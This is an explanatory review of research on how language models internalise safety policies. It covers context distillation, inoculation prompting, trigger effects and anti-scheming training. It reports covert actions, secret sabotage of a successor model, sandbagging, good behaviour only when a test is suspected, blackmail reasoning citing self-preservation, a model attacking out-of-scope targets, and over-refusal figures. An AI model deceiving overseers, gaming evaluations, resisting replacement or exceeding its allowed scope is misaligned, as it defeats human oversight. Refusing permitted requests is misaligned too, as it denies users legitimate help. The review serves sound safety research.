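| Avoids a phrase banned by the developer message | 90.9 | 78.9 | 66.1 | 43.9 |
| Resists a user trying to trigger "access granted" | 78.0 | 72.8 | 63.9 | 51.2 |
| Keeps the system prompt secret | 83.2 | 99.3 | 88.1 | 86.7 |

Both models became better at applying policies to text, but in most of these tests they became worse at following instructions in their own prompts, even though OpenAI had also trained them to respect the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI doesn't know why, and recommends using the guards only to classify content. These results don't show that learning to judge content caused the decline, because training a model narrowly for one task often weakens its other skills. Banning a phrase is also much simpler than setting a safety policy, so the results may not extend to safety policies.

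A guard model can still enforce a policy that an assistant wouldn't follow. OpenAI uses Safety Reasoner to check other models' outputs and block unsafe ones, and in some launches such checks have taken up to 16% of total computing power. To find out whether being good at judging content by a policy makes a model better at following that policy, researchers would need to test one model as both judge and assistant, with the same requests and the same pairs of opposed policies. They could then count how often the model gives an answer that it correctly marks as a violation when judging.

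## Experiments that take the policy or its prompt away

A removal test takes the policy out of the prompt, and how to interpret the result depends on what the prompts contained in training. Some researchers keep the policy out of the model's prompt throughout training because they want the model to behave as if the policy were there. If such a model behaves safely in the test, the training worked as intended. Others put the same policy text in every training prompt and remove it only for the test. If their model then stops behaving safely, it may have been relying on what the policy says, or it may have learned to react to the presence of a familiar text.

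### Training a model to do without the policy

Context distillation goes back to papers from 2021 and 2022. An early use was to make a model act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant without a prompt describing that character. OpenAI's deliberative alignment uses a form in which the model learns from finished examples. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which the model writes its own answers without the prompt, and a copy that has the prompt supplies corrections.

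*PolicyAlign*, whose developers are mostly at Alibaba, applies this version to safety policies. It starts with two copies of one model, a teacher with the policy in its prompt and a student without it. GPT-5.4 writes requests that would violate the policy, and the student answers them. At every token of the student's answer, the training compares the two copies' probabilities for each possible next token and moves the student's towards the teacher's. This needs no grader and no examples of good answers.

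Write *p* for the student, *q* for the teacher, *ŷ* for the student's answer and *ŷ*₍<ₜ₎ for the part of it before position *t*. As before, *x* is the request and *c* is the policy. Training minimises

E[ Σₜ KL( *p*(· | *x*, *ŷ*₍<ₜ₎) ‖ *q*(· | *x*, *c*, *ŷ*₍<ₜ₎) ) ]

Only the teacher is given the policy. The reverse KL divergence between the student and the teacher has that name because it averages over the student's probabilities rather than the teacher's.

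Suppose that an answer to the lock-picking question can begin with only two tokens, "Sure" and "Sorry". The student gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The teacher, which has a policy against lock-picking instructions, gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence at this position is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.95) ≈ 2.601 − 0.225 ≈ 2.38

The large term comes from "Sure", which has a high probability under the student and a low one under the teacher. If training brings the student's probability for each token to 0.5, the divergence falls to 0.83, and it reaches zero when the two copies assign the same probabilities.

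The measure penalizes a student only slightly for becoming stricter than its teacher, which could in principle encourage over-refusal. If the student's probability of "Sure" falls to 0.001, the divergence is only 0.05, whereas forward KL, which averages over the teacher's probabilities, would be 0.15. PolicyAlign's developers chose reverse KL because they cared more about stopping the student from doing what the teacher rarely does than about reproducing everything the teacher might do.

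If the student begins with "Sure", the comparison continues from there. The teacher might continue with "but I can't explain how to open it", so the student also learns to recover from a bad start, which fixed examples of good answers don't contain.

### How the student behaves without the policy

For the main experiment, the developers adapted a policy from a risk framework by NIST, the US standards agency. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over four benchmarks, and the share of harmless requests that sound alarming, taken from XSTest, that the models answered. Only the second row comes from tests with the policy in the prompt.

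| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, attacks that succeed | Llama-3.2-3B, harmless requests answered | Qwen2.5-7B, attacks that succeed | Qwen2.5-7B, harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3% | 92.0% | 31.5% | 94.4% |
| Policy in the prompt | 8.2% | 68.8% | 19.3% | 85.2% |
| Fine-tuning on compliant answers | 5.6% | 73.2% | 8.0% | 81.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, policy in the grader's prompt | 5.6% | 79.4% | 7.5% | 82.0% |
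| PolicyAlign | 4.7% | 90.0% | 7.0% | 88.8% |

The internaliser fits these results best. A policy reader or a triggered refuser would go back to answering lock-picking questions once the policy was gone, so neither can explain these gains. A cautious refuser would do badly on XSTest, but the PolicyAlign students lost only a few points there, even though their training requests were all harmful.

It's less clear what the students internalised. The original Qwen2.5-7B already resisted direct requests, giving harmful answers to only 2.2% of those in StrongREJECT. Most of the improvement was on disguised requests, such as those in the Fortress benchmark, where attack success fell from 61% to 15%. The students may have learned to handle disguised requests by applying what they already knew about harm, without learning anything specific to the NIST policy.

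Policies from the professions are a better test because they contain duties that a model is less likely to follow by default. The developers trained Qwen2.5-7B on a policy drawn from the code of ethics of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. On one set of harmful financial requests, the average harmfulness of its answers fell from 4.3 to 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 5. It still answered 99.3% of harmless financial requests, compared with 85.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. But with an average of 2.2, many answers were still at least somewhat harmful, and much of the improvement may come from a general idea of financial misconduct rather than the specific text of the code. Training a second student model on an edited version of the code would show whether the text matters.

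The student also did better than a model with the policy in its prompt, which it wouldn't do by copying alone. One likely reason is that the teacher also changes. Its weights are a moving average of the student's, and each update combines 99% of the old teacher with 1% of the current student. With one update per training step, the original model's share after 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. The student is therefore trained to match a teacher that has become safer, so the result no longer quite fits the definition of context distillation.

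### Picking the requests that the policy changes

The requests that GPT-5.4 writes vary in quality, and the student may already refuse many of them. PolicyAlign therefore scores each request before training. The student answers without the policy, giving *y*_S, and the teacher answers with it, giving *y*_T. The score is

*s*(*x*) = ℓ(*y*_S) − ℓ(*y*_T)

where ℓ is the average log-probability per token that the student assigns to an answer when it has no policy. Suppose that the student gives the tokens of its own lock-picking instructions a typical probability of 0.7, and those of the teacher's refusal 0.1. The score is ln 0.7 − ln 0.1, or about 1.95. If the student would have refused anyway, the two terms are close and the score is near zero. The developers keep the requests with the highest scores.

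The filter is in effect a removal test on every candidate request. With the same number of training requests, Qwen2.5-7B resisted 87.6% of WildJailbreak attacks when the developers used the filter and 74.1% when they picked requests at random. About 26% of the attacks therefore succeeded with random selection, compared with 14% after ordinary fine-tuning, so much of PolicyAlign's advantage seems to come from choosing the right requests.

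Even with the filter, PolicyAlign did worse than fine-tuning on WildJailbreak for two of the four models tested, though fine-tuning made all four refuse many more harmless requests. A high filter score shows only that the policy changes the answer, not that the change is right. If the policy confused the teacher in some cases, the filter would favour them.

### A teacher that receives only a verdict

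*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, May 2026) describes a closely related method. The "safety tax" is the reasoning ability that a model loses in safety training. The teacher is a frozen copy of the original model, and the loss averages forward and reverse KL.

Their teacher also has no real policy, since its prompts don't explain what makes a request harmful. For requests that the dataset labels harmful, the prompt states that the request is harmful and adds, "Your only allowed action is to refuse." For the others, the prompt states that the request is safe and forbids refusing.

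To choose the refusal prompt, Fu and colleagues measured the teacher flip rate, which is the share of harmful requests that the original model answers unsafely without the prompt and safely with it. If the model answers 80 of 100 requests unsafely, and the prompt makes 60 of those answers safe, the flip rate is 60%. Measuring this rate requires no training. GPT-5.5 wrote 30 candidate prompts, and the researchers trained students with three of them.

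Prompts with higher flip rates produced safer students. On Qwen3-0.6B, a one-sentence prompt flipped 11% of answers, and the student trained with it gave harmful answers to 73% of requests in HarmBench, a standard set. The strictest prompt flipped 78%, and its student gave harmful answers to 5%. Over-refusal also increased with the flip rate in Fu and colleagues' own figures, although they write that it didn't. Refusals of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak rose from 0.3% to 23.5%, but the size of the increase depended heavily on the mix of training requests.

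The main comparison was with fine-tuning on fixed answers that the model had written itself under a similar prompt. Across five models, training on the student's own fresh answers reduced harmful answers by a further 4.7 percentage points on average, and the models scored 3 points higher on reasoning. Over-refusal also fell on average, but on Qwen3-1.7B refusals of harmless WildJailbreak requests rose from 7.6% to 20.8%.

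The teacher and the original model disagreed most in the first ten tokens of an answer, especially at words such as "Sure" and "Here", and the disagreement had mostly faded after the thirtieth token. The training seems to act mainly on the point where the model commits to helping or refusing. However, the students learned more than an opening phrase. In one attack, the attacker writes the first words of a harmful answer for the model, which would defeat a model that had only learned to start with "Sorry". This attack never succeeded against the two larger Qwen students. The students did worse against PAIR, the prompt-rewriting attack, which succeeded more often against them than against the fine-tuned versions for three of the five models.

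These students pass a removal test, as would models that had internalised a policy or that were somewhat cautious about what they answer, but their teacher had no rules to pass on. They must have learned from the labels and from the model's earlier training which requests to refuse.

### Putting the policy back

If a model has internalised a policy, putting the policy back in the prompt should make no difference. *When Context Returns* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 combinations of model and task. The tasks included medical questions, the classification of harmful posts, small text games and mathematics. In each combination, a student model had learned to work without a prompt that its teacher had. Restoring the prompt made the student less accurate in 8 of the 14.

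This can happen because the training objective compares the teacher with the student's behaviour *without* the prompt and does not constrain what the student does *with* it.

To remedy this, the researchers add a penalty for the divergence *D* between the student's own answers without the prompt and with it. By a standard inequality, restoring the prompt can change the probability of a correct answer by at most √(*D*/2) on average, so a *D* of 0.02 limits the change to 0.1. In 12 of the 14 combinations, the penalty reduced the share of correct answers that became wrong when the prompt was restored. The average reduction was 7.2 percentage points.

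PolicyAlign's objective leaves the same gap. An operator who keeps the policy in a PolicyAlign student's prompt as an extra precaution can't assume that this helps. The remedy of training a model to answer identically with and without the policy could also teach it to ignore later edits to the policy, and only a swap test would reveal this.

### How a fixed prompt becomes a trigger

The opposite design, which uses a prompt in training and removes it for the test, comes mostly from research on how to stop a model from learning something bad. In inoculation prompting, developers whose training data contains a bad behaviour add an instruction that asks for that behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, apply this to code that passes tests without solving the problem. They tell the model to hard-code the solution during training, then remove the instruction,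 and find that the model has learned less of the cheating than it does when trained without the instruction.

Another paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, gives a simpler example in which every training answer is in Spanish and in capitals. If the training prompt includes "You always speak in Spanish", the model writes in capitals but in English once that instruction is removed. The usual explanation is that the instruction already gets the model to answer in Spanish, so training does little to make it use Spanish in general.

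The same reasoning implies a problem for safety policies. If a policy in every training prompt already makes the model refuse lock-picking questions, training puts little pressure on the model to learn to refuse them without the policy.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined a cruder explanation, which they call conditionalisation. A model may tie whatever it learns to any text that was always present in training, whatever the text means. To test this, they replaced inoculation prompts with irrelevant ones, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus or a statement that the model is a perfume designer in New York. If a trained behaviour also disappears when an irrelevant sentence is removed, the sentence's meaning can't be the cause.

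The experiments used seven setups, most of them from earlier papers. In one, about 10,000 training answers combined two traits, such as French and playfulness. The other six used the Spanish answers in capitals, bad medical advice, insecure code, answers that exploit a stated marking scheme, programming problems, and persuasive forum posts. In five setups, training with some irrelevant prompts suppressed the trained traits when the test omitted those prompts. In the Spanish setup, irrelevant prompts had the opposite effect on ordinary chat, and the programming results were inconclusive.

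A fixed inoculation prompt could also suppress more than its target. When the training prompt asked for a playful response, the model was later less playful and also used less French, although the prompt didn't mention French. The researchers then replaced the single prompt with thousands of rewordings, so that no exact text was always present. This restored most of the French but increased playfulness only slightly.

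Results in other setups were less consistent. Training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model starts to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. One fixed inoculation prompt reduced this, but the reduction vanished when the researchers reworded the prompt. Even a change as small as training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant" made emergent misalignment look noticeably rarer.

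*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* attributes part of inoculation's measured effect to conditionalisation, but doesn't claim that the earlier findings were wrong. Riché and Warncke think that when inoculation works well, it works mainly as its inventors describe. They can't tell how much of the effect comes from conditionalisation, and the share varies greatly between setups. They also used fairly weak models and one training run for each data point. Some of their inoculation prompts described exactly what the data taught, which leaves a model with almost nothing to learn and produces the same apparent suppression without either inoculation or conditionalisation.

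Later evidence supports the view that the prompt's meaning matters. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation prompts cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models, and that prompts asking for the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the test included the inoculation prompt. If the prompt were only a trigger, including it should have brought back all of the misbehaviour.

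In the lock-picking example, conditionalisation produces a triggered refuser, which behaves the same as a policy reader in a removal test. Rewording the policy while keeping its rules partly helps to distinguish them, because a model tied to the exact words would stop refusing, whereas a policy reader would keep refusing.

### Prompts with the same form and the opposite meaning

A trigger doesn't have to be an exact text. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on bad behaviour with inoculation prompts and then tried different system prompts. The models seemed well behaved without a prompt. The inoculation prompt brought the misbehaviour back, and so did harmless prompts of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning. Similarly, a model whose refusals are triggered by the presence of a policy will refuse lock-picking questions even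 when the policy permits them. Rewording the policy would not be enough to expose such a model, because the new text would still have the form of a policy.

Training can create triggers even when nobody adds a special prompt during training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On general questions with no system prompt, its answers were misaligned less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt that told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%, and for GPT-4.1 it was 31.2%. The format resembled the insecure code in the training data closely enough to trigger misaligned answers.

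A developer who tested these models only without a prompt would have thought them safe. Testing a model both with and without the prompt can still miss triggers that appear in neither condition.

These experiments, like those of Riché and Warncke, used supervised fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues found weaker triggers when they trained a model on answers it had written itself, or when the answers included reasoning, though some misbehaviour remained. Reinforcement learning on a safety policy usually trains a model on its own answers and includes reasoning, so its triggers may be weaker too.

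### Changing the prompt between writing and training

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same prompt to generate answers and to train on them. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) uses two. The model answers an input *x* under a prompt *c*₁ that discourages some misbehaviour. The answer *y* is scored, and training then adjusts *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*₂), the probability of that answer under a prompt *c*₂ that is more permissive of the misbehaviour. Context distillation is the special case in which *c*₂ is empty.

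In one experiment, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a faulty reward, which favoured lies missed by a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. The model wrote its answers under the instruction "be honest to the user", and was then trained on those answers with the instruction changed to "lie to the user". This is meant to give the model practice at being honest even when the prompt allows or requests dishonesty. The model deceived users less than models from ordinary training did, and scored better on a reward without the fault.

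The method helps because the reward is faulty. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, moving answers from a neutral prompt to the lying prompt left a deception rate of 6.0%, compared with 4.4% for ordinary training.

In an experiment more directly relevant to safety policies, Azarbal and colleagues trained a model with rewards from a judge that used easily exploited criteria, such as keywords or length. When they used the same prompt to generate responses and to train on them, the model learned to exploit the criteria more, even if the prompt told it not to. An instruction in the prompt therefore doesn't protect a model from a judge that rewards breaking it. The model may learn that ignoring the instruction earns more reward.

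The model misbehaved a great deal when the researchers did the opposite, encouraging misbehaviour in the prompt while the model wrote its responses and removing that encouragement for training. This happened even when the scoring contained no mistakes. When researchers delete a prompt before training, the model still learns the behaviour the prompt encouraged, whether good or bad.

Recontextualisation also weakens obedience to prompts. At the start of the lie-detector experiment, only about 25% of the model's answers were deceptive, but training could label every answer, honest or deceptive, as a response to "lie to the user". The model could reasonably learn not to follow prompts. In another experiment, which trained a model with a reward for flattery, the model scored about 2 points lower on a test of following precise instructions than it did after ordinary training (55.5% versus 57.6%).

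A developer who applied this to the lock-picking model would generate refusals under the forbidding policy and train the model on them under the permissive one. That should produce an internaliser rather than a policy reader. The model would then fail a swap test because the developer had trained it to. Such training makes sense only for rules that no operator may change.

### When the instruction stays but loses its influence

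An instruction can also lose its effect while it remains in the prompt. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested this on 13 models without training them. The first user message gave an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA". They then inserted between 1 and 50 turns in which the assistant answered "EU" instead, and asked a new question.

Averaged over all lengths, the models obeyed the instruction 27% of the time when it called for a fixed word or sentence, ranging from 1% for Qwen3-235B to 99% for Llama-3.3-70B. They obeyed it 43% of the time when it set a task, such as translating into Russian after a history of French translations. Follow-up experiments suggested that the rate was higher for tasks because the earlier answers varied, and a model copies a repeated word more easily than a repeated kind of answer. Real conversations are varied, so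 the 27% figure probably exaggerates the problem.

Reasoning raised obedience on tasks from 57% to 92% for GPT-5.2 and from 4% to 60% for Hermes-4-70B. But Hermes sometimes reached the right answer in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one.

The content of an instruction also mattered for some models. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87% of the time when told to say a fixed sentence that agreed with its training, such as that it loves being helpful or that the earth is round, and 6% of the time when told to say the opposite. The average gap across models was only 12 percentage points, and several models had none.

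This complicates tests of safety policies, because most such policies agree with what a model has already learned about safety. Under pressure, the model will appear to follow the policy in its prompt even though much of its compliance comes from earlier training. A test of whether the model uses the policy needs at least some rules that its training doesn't favour.

Models can also follow a policy less often when it is part of a longer prompt. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tests conflicting instructions both on their own and inside realistic text, in 50 scenarios where agents use tools or write files. OpenAI's gpt-oss models followed the operator's instruction 76% to 85% of the time when it stood alone, but 46% to 70% of the time when it was part of an operator prompt of about 200 words. The conflicting instructions were also in longer texts, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.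 In 25 of the 26 model settings, the model followed the later instruction more than half of the time. A model that passes a swap test with two short policies may therefore do much worse with the prompts that operators write.

### Why the same behaviour doesn't show the same reasons

A student that passes every removal test and refuses lock-picking questions exactly as its teacher does may still not share the policy's reasons, because the training objective depends on the policy *c* only through the teacher's probabilities, *q*(· | *x*, *c*, *ŷ*₍<ₜ₎). If two policies lead the teacher to the same probabilities on every training request, they produce the same loss and the same student.

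One policy might forbid lock-picking instructions because they help burglars, and another because the company's insurer won't cover claims about locks. A teacher that refuses with a plain "Sorry, I can't help with that" under both would train identical students. More questions about locks, with or without the policy, can't show which reason a student has learned. That takes a different request, one where the two reasons lead to different answers. If asked how to switch off a neighbour's alarm, a student that had learned the burglary reason should refuse, while one that had learned only the insurance reason might help.

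If the teacher explains its refusals, its probabilities reflect the reasons, and the student learns to write them too. This makes the student more likely to apply those reasons to new cases, but doesn't guarantee it. Hermes and some of the models trained on written guidelines wrote correct reasoning and then gave the wrong answer.

The two self-distillation methods gave their teachers different prompts. PolicyAlign used a detailed policy, and Fu and colleagues used an order to refuse. Both produced students that refuse harmful requests far more often, even without any prompt, so benchmarks of harmful requests can't show which students learned from a policy. They also can't show that a student learned the reason for refusing from this training, because pretraining text already explains why people object to burglary.

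An experiment could avoid this problem by using an arbitrary rule, such as a ban on discussing one brand of lock, and giving different students different reasons for it. One policy might cite a lawsuit against the brand's maker and another a defect in the lock. The researchers would then remove the policy and ask the students about the maker's other products and about other makers' locks that have the same defect. Some developers try to teach reasons more directly by training on documents that explain the policy.

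## Agents trained on rules against deception, and what their written reasoning shows

A chain of thought puts a model's reasons in writing, so it should help distinguish models that behave alike for different reasons. For example, an agent that writes that a rule forbids lying and then tells the truth appears to be following the rule. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, trained two models to reason in this way and then examined how far to trust the reasoning. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) and OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describe the work.

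The aim was to prevent scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' goals while secretly pursuing others. Apollo Research found no evidence that current models proactively pursue long-term goals of this kind. The study therefore measured covert actions, a simpler behavior in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task.

Deception is harder to train away than a fault like rudeness. When a model stops deceiving in tests, it may have become honest or just better at hiding its deception.

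### Nine principles and two kinds of task

OpenAI published an abridged version of the rules, with nine principles. The central one, AS1, forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others tell the model to report violations, to treat a doubtful action as a violation, and to decline a task and alert someone if it can't stay within the rules. The model should make no exceptions in unfamiliar situations and accept no argument that the ends justify the means. It should also treat any instruction to deceive as a violation of OpenAI's mission. Unlike an ordinary operator's policy, AS1 is therefore supposed to apply regardless of what is in the prompt.

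Training followed deliberative alignment and started from the released versions of o3 and o4-mini. The principles were in the prompt while the models generated examples, but not during fine-tuning or the tests. As in the original method, the reward in reinforcement learning depended only on what the models did, not on their reasoning.

The original training environments gave the agent a task it could not finish without breaking a rule. For example, an agent might have to file a report today when a rule requires a signature that nobody can give. The correct response was to decline and explain the problem, but before training, the models often quietly broke the rule and finished the task. Because a model could earn full reward by declining every task, the researchers added nearly identical environments in which the agent could finish the task without breaking the rule.

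### The fall in covert actions

Researchers built 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments in total, independently of the training environments. Besides rule-breaking, the evaluations covered behaviours that included sabotage, cheating on tasks, misrepresenting facts and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The settings ranged from software engineering to company offices and strategic games. The table shows how often the two models acted covertly, and how often they wrote that they were in an evaluation.

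| Measure | o3, before | o3, after | o4-mini, before | o4-mini, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Reasoning that mentions an evaluation | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold in environments unlike those used in training. The model improved on such a wide range of tests that it must have learned more than just to decline tasks with an awkward rule.

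The figures are conservative. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, one of the researchers explains that people read the reasoning behind every flagged action and counted only cases where the model had clearly written that it meant to deceive. A looser count would roughly double every number. However, a model that had stopped writing down its intentions would also score well on the strict count, and the fine-tuning examples, which contained only well-intentioned reasoning, could have taught it to do that. The looser count is somewhat reassuring, because if it doubles the figures both before and after training, the proportional fall is the same.

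In the remaining failures, the models sometimes did not mention the principles at all, and sometimes cited one but lied anyway. In a few cases they invented principles, as o1-preview had invented policies. The talk describes reasoning that presented AS1 as an instruction to lie.

The researchers also tried anti-scheming training on a version of o4-mini that they had first trained to secretly sabotage its successor. They called the successor GPT-5, though o4-mini never had access to the real one. The anti-scheming training made the model less likely to attempt sabotage, and when it still did, it tended to do so openly. In some runs it announced the sabotage beforehand and emailed people about it afterwards. o4-mini seems to have learned something specific about openness, since a model that had only become more cautious wouldn't do this. With further effort, testers still found cases of secret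 sabotage.

Finally, the researchers gave the anti-scheming version of o4-mini more reinforcement learning, mostly on coding, with over a hundred times the computing power of the anti-scheming training. Covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the original 8.7%. The model cited the principles 65.8% of the time, down from 81.5%. It also treated them more as suggestions, and in some transcripts it reasoned that finishing the task mattered more than avoiding deception.

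### Adding and removing the thought of a test

In any environment that looks like a test, a model that has learned to be honest only during honesty tests will get the same score as one that has learned to be honest in general. The first model resembles the triggered refuser in the lock-picking example, except that its trigger is signs of a test instead of the presence of a policy.

o3 sometimes behaved this way even before the anti-scheming training. The researchers showed it a transcript of itself sandbagging, asked it to grade the transcript, and told it that a finding of sandbagging would block its release. In some runs, Apollo Research reports, o3 answered honestly only because it had worked out that the whole situation was a test.

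Both models mentioned being in an evaluation more often after the training. An environment that looks artificial may also tempt the model less, so comparing samples that mention a test with those that don't can't show what effect the mention has. The researchers therefore edited o3's reasoning. When they removed passages that mentioned a test and had the model rewrite the chains of thought until no trace of the idea remained, covert actions rose from 13% to 24%. When they inserted the idea into chains of thought that didn't mention a test and let the model continue, covert actions fell from 24% to 18%. Thinking about a test therefore makes o3 act covertly less often, though it still did so in many of these samples.

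The thirtyfold fall may therefore have happened either because the models learned not to deceive or because they became better at spotting tests and behaving well in them.

The models' stated awareness of being tested can't explain much of the fall in covert actions. After training, o3 mentioned an evaluation in 4.5% of samples. Even if it would have acted covertly in all of those samples had it not thought it was being tested, that would account for only 4.5 points of the 12.6-point fall. If this awareness instead reduced covert actions by 11 points, the largest effect in the editing experiment, it would account for about half a point (0.045 × 11).

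Awareness of being tested is harder to rule out when the models don't mention it. To explain the whole fall in covert actions, it would have to be widespread and have a much larger effect than in the experiment, where it prevented at most about half of o3's covert actions. The training prevented 97%. But the training could itself have strengthened the effect, because a model that is honest whenever it suspects a test gets full reward in every training environment it recognises as a test.

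Anti-scheming training reduced deception less in a more realistic test. OpenAI used conversations that resemble real ChatGPT traffic, in which a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it hadn't. The training cut deception by about half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI doesn't fully understand why the reduction was smaller, but mentions models' awareness of being evaluated as one possible factor. The two sets of tests also use different methods, and principles written for scheming agents may work less well against everyday exaggeration.

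A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave better. Baek, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, suggest that some models misbehave in tests because they have learned that safety researchers find misbehaviour interesting. When the system prompt said that the models were in real use, they still classified 15% to 55% of interactions as evaluations. Text written in the style of an AI researcher raised the rate by 13 to 27 percentage points. Part of this suspicion may come from the experiment itself, because real users seldom ask a model whether it is in an evaluation. If Baek and colleagues are right, evaluators can't correct a test score just by assuming that the model behaves worse in real use.

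More results from the same tests cannot settle why a model reacts to them, a point that *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes formally. The paper distinguishes a model that has accidentally come to depend on some feature common in tests from one that uses the feature to pursue different aims in different settings. The two behave identically within the tests.

### From citing a rule to acting on it

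In most of their honest runs, the trained models gave the right principle as their reason. To conclude from this that the principle made them honest, one has to accept four claims:

1. The rule in the chain of thought is one that the developer actually taught.
2. The model hadn't already settled on its action when it wrote the rule down.
3. The rule, and not some other part of the reasoning, led to the action.
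4. The chain of thought doesn't leave out a more important reason.

In the anti-scheming study, the models usually cited the principles accurately, which anyone with the list can check. But accurate citations are weak evidence of anything further, because the training taught the models to produce them. The researchers kept only examples that reasoned from the principles, and the share of o4-mini's reasoning that cited them rose from zero to 81.5%. The model would have learned to write these citations whether or not they affected what it did next.

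In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) examined whether a model's decision to refuse or comply is still open when it starts to reason. They studied four openly available reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, on thousands of harmful and harmless requests. They recorded each model's internal activations at the first token of its reasoning and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from them whether the model would refuse. Given one response that ended in refusal and one that didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The first word alone was nearly useless for predicting refusal.

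A good prediction doesn't mean that the model has already decided. Some harmful requests are blunter than others, and the probe could succeed by detecting bluntness, which then leads the model to reason its way to a refusal. Ri and colleagues therefore also intervened. They cut each chain of thought after its first fifth and had the model answer eight times from that point. If a share *q* of the answers are refusals, their measure of how open the outcome remains is

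4 · *q* · (1 − *q*)

This measure is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all agree. Its average was below 0.2, roughly the value when one answer in twenty disagrees with the rest. Later reasoning rarely changed the outcome.

However, a model trained on a policy may cite it in the first fifth of its reasoning, so this result doesn't show that the citation has no effect. It is more relevant to compare reasoning with no reasoning. Switching reasoning off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Where reasoning changed the outcome, it made three of the models more likely to comply overall and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse, for both harmful and harmless requests. It traded safety off against over-refusal without improving both.

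Ri and colleagues also looked for swings in the text, for example from "this seems fine" to "this would break the rules". These occurred in 15% to 34% of the chains of thought. To measure the effect of each swing, they generated 100 answers from just before it and 100 from just after. Between 71% and 92% of the swings made no statistically significant difference, and about three quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already agreed. With 100 answers on each side, the test could miss a shift of a few percentage points. The swings that did have a significant effect almost always moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so the written reasoning sometimes reflects a real change in the likely answer.

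The study also tested STAR-1, which resembles deliberative alignment and fine-tunes a model on about 1,000 examples of reasoning grounded in safety policies. On Qwen3-8B, it cut successful attacks from 86.9% to 41.0% but raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 45.5%. On GPT-OSS-20B, it raised successful attacks from 26.5% to 71.7% and lowered over-refusal from 44.9% to 14.8%. These results are worse than STAR-1's results in the experiments on looking up rules, partly because Ri and colleagues chose unusually hard requests. The training reduced the number of swings in the text but did not much reduce the number that affected the answer.

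This result is a reason for caution about reasoning that cites policies, but it may not apply to OpenAI's method, because STAR-1 has no reinforcement learning stage and uses few examples. It may also not apply to agents. A chatbot request is often easy to judge at first sight, whereas an agent may discover only after several steps that it can't finish its task honestly. Earlier work that Ri and colleagues cite found that models' answers to reasoning problems can be predicted well from the first tokens when the questions are easy, but much less well when they are hard.

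### Whether the cited rule makes the difference

Even where reasoning affects an action, the sentence that cites the rule may not be the part that affects it. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested a similar question by resampling, that is, removing a sentence from the reasoning and having the model continue from there. In the test scenarios, four reasoning models could blackmail someone, and their reasoning sometimes mentioned self-preservation. These statements had almost no effect on the decision, though a reader would probably have named self-preservation as the motive. The KL divergence was 0.001 to 0.003, which, by the inequality used earlier for restored prompts, limits the average change in the probability of blackmail to about 4 percentage points. The sentences in which the models formed a plan had a larger effect.

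The anti-scheming researchers could test citations of AS1 with the same procedure they used for thoughts about tests. They would remove every citation, have the model rewrite the passage until it stopped citing AS1, and see whether covert actions increased.

The published figures already suggest that citing the principles isn't necessary for good behaviour. After anti-scheming training, 18.5% of o4-mini's samples didn't cite them. If the model had taken covert actions in those samples as often as it did before training, they alone would have produced an overall rate of 1.6% (0.185 × 8.7%), but the actual overall rate was 0.3%. After the extra coding training, the same calculation gives 3.0%, compared with an actual 0.8%. The model may have left the principles out mainly when it had no reason to deceive anyone, which would explain part of the gap. The rest of the gap suggests that the training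 made o4-mini more honest even when it didn't write the rules down, as one would expect of a model that has internalised them.

Citing the principles didn't guarantee honesty either, since the models sometimes quoted one and then lied. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a more recent gap between reasoning and behavior. The UK government's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In a group of runs chosen because the model was likely to overstep, Astra always considered the challenge's scope in its reasoning but still often attacked targets outside it.

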